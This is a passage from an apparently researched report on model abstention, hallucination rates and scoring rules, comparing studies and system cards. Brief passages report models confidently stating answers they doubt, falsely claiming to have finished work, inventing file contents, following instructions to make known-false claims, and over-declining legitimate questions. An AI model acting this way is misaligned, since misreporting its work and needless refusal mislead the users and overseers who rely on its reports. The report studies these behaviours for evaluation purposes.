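Pan and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four prompts that differed in how strongly they urged caution and in how many of their ten worked examples showed a refusal, from none to six. In all five models they report, accuracy was lower in the most cautious results than in the least cautious ones, by 0.4 to 1.3 times the model's average accuracy. Conditional accuracy, the share of attempts that were right, was higher. A model that gives fewer right answers but is right in a larger share of its attempts must also give fewer wrong answers, so accuracy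 and fabrication scores both fell in every model. This directly supports the claim that willingness to answer can move both scores.

The index varied much less across the four prompts. Its standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 31% for accuracy, 39% for the refusal rate and 19% for conditional accuracy. Gemma-3-12B was again the exception, at 23%, while the other four models were between 3% and 9%.

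Pan and colleagues also compared the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average. This is weak evidence, because once the totals are fixed, a table of four counts has only one free number, and almost any model with one adjustable parameter can match it. The stability of the index across prompts is a better test of the assumption, as is a second check in which they asked models each question 100 times and used the frequency of refusals to predict errors. Refusal frequency tended to predict errors better in models with a higher Refusal Index (correlation 0.85).

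A new kind of question can change how well a model chooses what to decline, even if a prompt changes only how often it declines. For five models, the index of this skill averaged 0.48 on questions written from Wikipedia, 0.32 when half the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when half came with contradictory passages.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps 14 such models recall facts. Depending on the model, they raised an effort setting, raised a limit on reasoning length, or added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They gave the models no search tools and told most of them to answer only when sure.

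Accuracy changed little for most models, but the fabrication rate on SimpleQA rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's short-reasoning and long-reasoning replies to the same question. They kept the questions on which exactly one reply was wrong, then checked whether the other was a correct answer or an abstention.

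| Model, on SimpleQA | Change in fabrication rate | What the other reply was |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Up 25 points | 95.0% of new wrong answers replaced abstentions |
| Grok-3 mini | Down 4.4 points | 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Down more than 12 points | 88.8% of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions |

The pattern for gpt-oss-20b was similar on two other factual tests, where more than 85% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. The fabrication rate in these models evidently followed the attempt rate. But the percentages would be high for any model that declines many more questions than it gets right, since it probably declined any question it didn't answer wrongly the first time. The percentages also leave out new attempts that were right, so the flat accuracy scores are more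 informative about how often new attempts succeeded. If gpt-oss-20b gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred questions and hardly any more right ones, almost all its extra attempts failed.

Pan and colleagues also used SimpleQA, but in their experiment, prompting models to be more willing to answer also produced more right answers. The threshold model may explain the difference. Their most cautious prompt probably suppressed many answers that models were fairly sure of, and a less cautious prompt restored them. If a model already answers whenever it is fairly sure, making it more willing to answer mostly adds bad guesses.

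Longer reasoning may also raise a model's confidence without lowering its threshold. In one example, gpt-oss-20b declined a question after brief reasoning, but with more effort it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", invented supporting details, and answered wrongly. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that the model's eventual wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through its long reasoning, compared with 46% for short reasoning, and interpret this as settling on an answer earlier. These positions are weaker evidence of growing confidence than the example is, because the long reasoning was more than eight times as long, so 17% of it is about three times as many words as 46% of the short reasoning.

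Longer reasoning has a different effect when a model can search. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts, GPT-5 mini with a search tool went from 41.2% right and 16.6% wrong to 53.0% right and 8.0% wrong as it reasoned longer. Its attempt rate rose only from 58% to 61%. Without search, its accuracy stayed flat and its fabrication rate rose by more than 10 points. Longer reasoning therefore improved the answers when it brought in new information, and otherwise mainly produced more answers. This is consistent with the bound on wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues derive.

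### Telling a model what an error costs

If a model compares its confidence with a threshold, an evaluator should be able to move the threshold by stating the penalty for a wrong answer. Moon tested this with a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for use in prompts. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. This is equivalent to giving 0 points for an abstention and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

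The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With a line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Stating a rule made the models more cautious, but raising the penalty did not. Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points between the 50% and 90% thresholds, when it should have risen. With the line, abstention was already too high to rise much. However, four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions under this prompt raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

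Wording affected abstention far more than the size of the penalty did. At the 75% threshold, the model abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. When the prompt permitted abstention but gave no threshold, the model abstained 55% of the time.

Poor self-knowledge could explain some of this, because a model can't follow the rule if it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed the models their own answers, told them how likely each answer was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. This suggests that poor self-knowledge wasn't the only problem, although a model that responds gradually will score well below 1, and some of the models relied partly on their own assessment instead of the stated probability.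 Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers under the same rule, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

GPT-4o responded more clearly to stated thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues told it to rate its confidence privately and decline if it was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. It declined more often as the threshold rose, but didn't follow the rule exactly. When its confidence, measured separately beforehand, was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered under the rule. Its decisions were also too sensitive to its confidence. A 1-point rise in confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the threshold, whereas exact compliance would give 1 point. The offset was 1.49 points for Qwen 80B,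 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

Gemma also needed different wording. Under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, its confidence did predict when it would decline. Larger models can thus follow a stated threshold to some extent, but how well depends on the phrasing.

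Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. Each model answered every question and was then asked whether its answer was true. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into an estimated chance of being right, and withheld any answer whose estimate fell below the threshold.

| Threshold applied outside the model | Answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
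|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 75% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 46% | 32% | 14% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published coverage and scores. The threshold changes how many of the model's answers reach the reader, but not the answers themselves, and both scores rise as it falls. About two-thirds of the answers added between the strictest and loosest settings were right. The small models therefore had a usable signal of their own reliability, but they barely used it to follow the stated rule. The signal doesn't always carry over to new questions. Conversions fitted on one set of trivia questions let through too many wrong answers on a second set with more obscure subjects, and at the 75% threshold the method scored worse than declining every question.

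### Changing confidence inside the model

The confidence GPT-4o showed before it had the option to decline predicted its later refusals, but this correlation doesn't establish that confidence caused them. Both could depend on something else, such as the question's difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues checked several alternatives, including difficulty, the question's topic and wording, and how easily a search system could find relevant text. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of them.

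They then intervened in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity can be inspected. From questions the model had answered correctly, they selected 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 where the preference was weak. They subtracted the average internal activity on the weak-preference questions from the average on the strong-preference ones to get a direction. On 500 new multiple-choice questions, they added a multiple of this direction to the model's activity to make it more confident, or subtracted it to make it less confident. Without intervention, the model declined 28.2% of the questions.

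| Gemma 3 27B | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Right, of attempted questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right, of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 14% | 43% |

Multiplying the share of questions attempted by conditional accuracy gives the last two rows. They show most clearly that changing how readily one model answers can move both scores. The model attempted about 60 more questions per hundred, and got 30 of them right and 29 wrong. The split is even partly because each question had four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. On open-ended questions, the extra answers would probably be wrong more often.

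It is less certain that the experiment changed confidence itself. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the decision rule, meaning how likely the model was to decline at a given level of confidence. They define the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of declining. But in this experiment the model always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than every answer. The difference between these two probabilities is therefore nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain. The researchers also built the direction from the preference for answering over declining, so it could just as well represent willingness to answer as belief that an answer is right.

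Two other findings make a role for confidence more plausible. In all four models tested, the model's verbal rating of its own answer also predicted abstention, even after accounting for the probability it gave that answer. In Gemma, both measures could be read from internal activity just before the model answered. These are again correlations, though, and the verbal ratings predicted whether answers were right less well than the probabilities did.

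### Wrong answers when the right one was likely

Some errors don't fit a threshold model, which treats a wrong answer as a guess that the language model should have withheld. In what Yeom and colleagues call a "commitment failure", a model answers wrongly even though it assigned a total of at least 20% probability to the different ways a right answer could begin. When the answer was St. Basil's Cathedral, for example, one model split about 50% of its probability among "Saint", "St" and "C", while "Mos", the start of a different answer, had 31%. The model always picks the single most probable word fragment, so it started with "Mos" and got the question wrong.

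Commitment failures were more common in larger instruction-tuned Llama models. They made up 16% of wrong answers in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter model. They also rose from 13% to 26% of all questions, so the increase is not just a result of larger models making fewer other errors.

However, about 80% of these cases could be like the Adam Smith and Adam Levine example, since the model began with a fragment that fitted the right answer and then went wrong. Cases like the cathedral, where the first fragment didn't fit any accepted answer, made up only 3% to 10% of wrong answers, but they are stronger evidence that the model had the right answer available.

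Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning because base models didn't show the same change in confidence. In the narrower group of cases, the average probability of the wrong first fragment rose with size in instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. It stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size. The comparison supports a combined effect of size and instruction tuning, but the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others, and each model's average covers a different set of questions.

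If a better method of choosing among answers turned some commitment failures into right answers, accuracy would rise and fabrication would fall while the attempt rate stayed the same.

### Training a model to answer or decline

*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. On questions that a model should decline to answer, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science. In one of the pairs, s1.1 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B, accuracy on answerable reasoning problems also rose. A greater propensity to answer would produce both changes, but better reasoning could also explain the gain in accuracy, so the two changes need not have the same cause.

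The reasoning models' working often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. A successful intervention might therefore only need to make a model's final answer reflect the doubts already in its working. Li and Gu (2026) tried this in *AbstentionOPSD* with a single training example, a problem that asked for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call without giving the initial rate. They gave one copy of a Qwen3 model a two-sentence instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain from unanswerable ones. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's word-by-word probabilities. The training took ten steps and used no correct answers or labels.

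| Qwen3-4B, 744 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined, of unanswerable questions | 47.0% | 86.1% |
| Correctly answered, of answerable questions | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Wrongly declined, of answerable questions | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Gave an answer after noting that information was missing | 42.7% | 4.5% |

The last row covers only unanswerable questions on which the model's own reasoning had identified the problem. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, and equally well before and after training. Training seems to have changed what the model did about missing information but not its ability to detect it.

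A rough signal-detection calculation is consistent with this. It treats declining as the positive response and counts the number of questions the model wrongly declined before training as 0.5 instead of zero. Sensitivity (d') is about 2.9 both before and after training, but the criterion (c) falls from about 1.5 to 0.4, so the trained model needed much less evidence of a problem to decline. The figures before training are imprecise because they depend on the value substituted for zero.

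The effect spread beyond arithmetic to history and graduate-level science. But when Li and Gu put the missing initial rate back into the payphone problem and repeated the training, the model declined no more unanswerable questions than before. Five short non-mathematical training examples, each missing a necessary detail, raised correct abstention to 77% on average. These results are good evidence for a tendency that operates across subjects, at least for questions with missing information. Li and Gu warn that the method may not help with ordinary factual errors, where the model shows no sign of doubt.

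The tendency appears to be separate from refusing harmful requests. Li and Gu compared the weight change that training on the payphone problem would produce with the change that would strengthen safety refusals. The cosine similarity was −0.03, compared with 0.81 for a batch of other unanswerable questions. After training, the model still refused none of the harmless requests in a safety test, and its refusals of harmful ones rose from 93.8% to 98.4%, a difference of only about three requests. Son and colleagues found much more overlap between the two kinds of refusal, but they compared internal activity rather than weight changes. The same internal signals could contribute to both kinds of refusal even if training can adjust each separately.

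Training can also tie abstention closely to a particular prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the open models, to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. At a 75% threshold it answered about 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words."

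### One disposition or many thresholds

These experiments strongly support the causal part of the answer-propensity hypothesis. Within a single model, cautious prompts, changes to internal activity and an outside threshold each moved accuracy and fabrication in the same direction. The main exception is longer reasoning, which often raised fabrication alone. The experiments provide less evidence about whether each model has a general disposition that would explain differences between models.

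The best evidence here for a general disposition is that the models in Pan and colleagues' study that declined most often in one setting tended to do so in the others. Across eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and four other tests), agreement between the rankings of models by refusal rate was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings would give about 0.25. Agreement fell to 0.44 after the researchers removed the part of each refusal rate that they could predict from accuracy. That adjustment probably removed some of the differences in willingness to answer, as well as differences in knowledge, because declining questions lowers accuracy. The settings were not fully independent, since half used the same questions and the prompts had a common format.

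A change of format can greatly change how models rank by abstention rate. Moon lists these rates for 12 open models with and without the line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain". With no scoring rule, OLMo 2 7B went from the lowest rate, 1%, to the second highest, 81%, while Phi-4 went from 6% to 18%. Across the 12 models, the rates with and without the line correlate at about −0.05 when there is no scoring rule and about 0.18 when the rule is set at a 75% threshold. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the same models answered the same questions in both formats, so a strong general disposition should have been easy to see.

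Zhao and colleagues told fourteen models to answer only when sure, but had to drop the instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline more than 80% of questions. *AbstentionBench* found that no model was consistently the best at abstaining across its 20 datasets. A model's threshold for answering thus seems to depend heavily on the kind of question and on how the prompt presents the option to decline. Models may still differ in a stable way under similar prompts. Most of the evidence that wording has large effects comes from small open models, and larger ones may be more consistent, as GPT-4o's partial compliance with stated thresholds suggests.

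## How scoring rules and reports can separate the two

A leaderboard that lists only accuracy doesn't show how often a model gave a wrong answer rather than declining. A model that gets 24% of questions right may have declined the other 76%, got them all wrong, or done some of each. The reader can infer that its fabrication rate is at most 76%, and that it would probably get at least 24% right if it had to answer everything. For a model with 95% accuracy, the same reasoning limits the fabrication rate to 5%, a much more useful bound. But a gap in accuracy between two models doesn't show which one knows more, because the lower-scoring model may have declined questions it would have got right.

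A reader who knows a model's accuracy can usually work out its shares of right, wrong and declined answers if the report also gives conditional accuracy, the net score or a hallucination rate with a known denominator. None of these numbers is enough alone. For example, a model could get a net score of zero by declining every question or by getting half right and half wrong.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

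Hiding abstentions may also change how developers build models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, argue that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c, while an abstention always scores 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering. Developers use such scores to choose training data, algorithms and models, so they tend to favor models that guess.

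The guesses come from an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only this way will have a hallucination rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach it to decline these questions, but declining may lower its accuracy score.

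Kalai and colleagues checked ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives it minimal credit. Its scoring guide awards 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that new hallucination tests will change little while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

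The proof shows which behavior maximizes the score, but not how much of models' guessing is due to leaderboards. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules, which the study did not do. The incentive to guess is evidently not decisive, since OpenAI released both o4-mini, which declined 1% of SimpleQA questions, and GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52%.

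### How large a penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for answering with confidence c is

c − k(1 − c)

This is positive when c is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, an evaluator sets t = k/(1 + k) and solves for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

An answer with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 points on average if errors carry no penalty, 0.2 points if each error loses 1 point, and −0.6 points if each loses 3. The rule is the same as Chow's, with his penalty for declining, λ, equal to 1 − t.

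In the version Moon tested, an abstention earns t points and an error earns nothing. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this into the penalty version, so the two versions rank models identically.

Evaluators have usually applied penalties for errors after a test, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

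### Four frontier models under open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on SimpleQA to see which scoring rules would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The first table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The wrong-answer figures were calculated for this report from the published scores, and could be off by a point because of rounding.

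| No scoring rule in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered both accuracy and the fabrication rate in all four models. It removed 10 to 32 wrong answers and 3 to 13 right ones per hundred questions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

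Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The second table gives the scores per hundred questions.

| Scoring rule in the prompt | No penalty | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now helped every model, with or without a penalty, but the gain without a penalty came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. With a penalty of 1, the check improved scores by 7 to 23 points even when the prompt did not mention the rule. The penalty is therefore the main reason abstaining improves scores. Stating the rule has a separate benefit, because it allows a normally cautious model to give correct answers it might otherwise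 withhold when wrong answers carry no penalty.

Claude Opus 4.5 attempted about 67% of the questions when the prompt did not mention scoring, while the other three models attempted 93% to 99%. When Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess if unsure, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the others' accuracy changed by at most a point. Claude's accuracy gap with GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4, so about two-thirds of the original gap seems to reflect willingness to answer rather than knowledge.

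They also reran OpenAI's comparison of two small models, using default settings, and got figures somewhat different from those in the GPT-5 system card.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
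| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

When both models answered nearly everything, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate and the two had similar fabrication rates. Most of the original gap in wrong answers therefore came from how often the models answered, not from a difference in knowledge. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got only about 9% of the extra ones right.

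### Rankings at different penalties

With a penalty of k, a model's score is A − kF, where A is accuracy and F is the fabrication rate. Two models tie when

k = (A₁ − A₂)/(F₁ − F₂)

In the original SimpleQA figures, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones per hundred questions than GPT-5-thinking-mini, so the two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2/49, or about 0.04, of the credit for a right one. GPT-5-thinking-mini leads at any higher penalty. In the newer run, they tie at about 0.08.

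The AA-Omniscience results from November 2025 show how much a ranking can change. The author calculated the scores below from published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Score per 100 questions | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 20 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 21 | 5 | −56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
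| A system that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tie for first on accuracy. Among the four models, Claude 4.1 Opus scores highest at penalties of 0.5 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scores highest at a penalty of 3, though a system that declines every question would score higher than all four at that penalty.

The Omniscience Index, the main score on this test, is the case k = 1. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divide by the number of questions and multiply by 100. Partially correct answers count as zero, like abstentions. Under this scoring, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The prompt encourages abstention but doesn't state the penalty, so the test is not an open rubric.

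A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest a future penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

A model can also get a good index score despite a high hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both the index and accuracy, but fifteenth on avoiding hallucination when it did not know the answer.

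### Comparing ways to report results

A single penalty score always combines knowledge with willingness to answer. Other kinds of report separate them to different degrees.

| Report | What it shows | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong and declined shares | How often the model answered, and its score at any penalty | Whether it declined from caution or lack of knowledge |
| Conditional accuracy | How reliable the answers it gave were | Knowledge and the choice of questions |
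| Accuracy at a matched attempt rate | Performance when models answer equally often | Knowledge and skill at choosing questions, unless all models answer everything |
| Curve of error against share answered | The results available at every level of caution | Quality of the answers and of the confidence measure |
| Estimates from a two-trait model | Separate values for knowledge and willingness | Skill at choosing questions, unless the model includes it |

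Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers takes almost no extra work and lets readers apply their own penalty for wrong answers. But if a model declines 60% of questions, the shares don't show whether it would have answered few or many of those correctly.

Conditional accuracy is more misleading because it depends on which questions a model attempts. Suppose a test has 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones. Models X and Y would each get 95% of the easy questions right, but X would get only 30% of the hard ones right, while Y would get 60%. If X answers only the easy questions, it gets 19 out of 20, a conditional accuracy of 95%. If Y answers everything, it gets 67 out of 100, a conditional accuracy of 67%. X looks far more reliable, even though Y would get more questions right if both answered everything. The same effect appeared in GPT-5-mini, whose conditional accuracy fell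 from 43% to 22% when it had to guess.

Matching attempt rates removes this advantage. The simplest way is to make every model answer every question, but this measures knowledge and not the ability to recognize a bad answer. To match models at a lower attempt rate, an evaluator can score the same percentage of each model's answers, choosing those with the highest confidence.

Repeating that at every possible rate produces a curve. The evaluator collects an answer and a confidence rating for every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and plots the error rate among the answers kept against the share of questions answered. For the calibrated model with evenly spread confidence described earlier, the error rate is 10% when it answers a fifth of the questions, 25% at half and 50% when it answers them all. Bold and cautious versions of this model sit at different points on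 the same curve. The right-hand end shows how much the model knows, how far the error drops toward the left shows how well its confidence identifies its errors, and the point where it would normally stop answering shows how willing it is to answer.

The consistency check allows a rough comparison at similar attempt rates. With the check, GPT-5 attempted about 56% of SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about 54%. GPT-5 did clearly better, getting 25% of its attempts wrong, compared with 37% for Opus 4.5. Without the check, the two had almost the same score at a penalty of 1 (5 and 7 points), because Opus 4.5 had declined many more questions.

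A full curve requires a confidence measure for every answer, and a poor measure can make a knowledgeable model look bad at choosing what to answer. Curves for two models can also cross, so one is better when it answers few questions and the other when it answers many. A two-trait statistical model doesn't need confidence ratings, but it requires question-by-question results from many models, and its estimates depend on its assumptions.

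The most practical combination for a public leaderboard is probably the three shares under a neutral prompt plus accuracy when every model must answer. The shares show what users would get by default, and the forced-answer accuracy shows how much of any accuracy gap between models remains when they cannot abstain.

### Objections to penalties

Setting a penalty for wrong answers requires a value judgment about how harmful they are. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, so no single penalty suits every use. Scoring by accuracy alone also involves a value judgment, because it treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions lets readers decide how to weigh them, although whoever designs a leaderboard still has to choose a headline score.

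Some users want a best guess. A person trying to remember the name of a film may prefer an unlikely suggestion to "I don't know". An open rubric allows for this by setting the penalty to zero. The harder problem is that users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test that always states one does not measure models' ordinary behavior. Grading replies only as right, wrong or declined also fails to capture a reply such as "I would guess 2005", which gives both an answer and a warning.

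Models may also fail to adjust to the stated penalty, as Moon's small models largely did. The four frontier models adjusted better: stating a penalty of 1 raised their scores at that penalty by 3 to 20 points, and abstention increased with the stated threshold in all cases but one. But they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than declining every question. An open-rubric score therefore partly measures how well a model follows the rule. Evaluators can examine rule-following separately by comparing a model's abstention rates at several penalties, or by applying the threshold outside the model.

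A lower fabrication score may reflect only caution, with no gain in knowledge or honesty. GPT-5-mini's fabrication rate was 21% or 77% depending on one instruction, although its stored knowledge was the same. Having less knowledge can even make it easier for a model to decline. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it has enough. Caution still helps users who would otherwise act on false answers, but reports should label it separately from knowledge.

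Honesty also needs its own tests, because a fabrication rate from a factual test can be a poor summary of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers several. Compared with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers to factual questions. It was also less honest on MASK, partly because it more often followed system-prompt instructions to make claims it recognized as false. Yet in simulated conversations and tasks, it less often invented the contents of files or user requests, and less often claimed to have finished work it had not done.

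### What system cards report

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives the shares of right, wrong and declined answers on the public AA-Omniscience questions, along with the net score. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than the previous model and gave more right and more wrong answers, the same pattern Artificial Analysis found with Fable 5.1. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. The change would have looked like an improvement if the card had reported only accuracy, and like a decline if it had reported only the fabrication rate.

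Anthropic graded the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. The main measure was right answers minus wrong ones, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's card. On Anthropic's own set of hard questions, the model was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33 points. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These cases matter because the shares of right, wrong and unsure responses show how often a model answered, but not whether it hid doubt when it did.

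OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists accuracy and hallucination rates for SimpleQA, but readers must work out the denominator and find the abstention rate by subtraction. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports that, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, about 0.8% of claims were wrong (1.5% for GPT-5.1) and 5.8% of replies contained a major error (8.8% for GPT-5.1). These figures are useful measures of what users see, but a model can lower its share of wrong claims by avoiding difficult ones, and its share of replies with an error by making fewer claims. Reporting the number of claims per reply and the share of requests declined would help distinguish greater caution from greater knowledge.

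Google's announcement of Gemini 3 followed the older practice. Kalai and colleagues cite it for presenting SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result, although the test's creators designed it to record abstentions separately. They also note that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included several tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, such as GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration error, but that can't replace an abstention rate, because a model that answered every question wrongly while stating 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.
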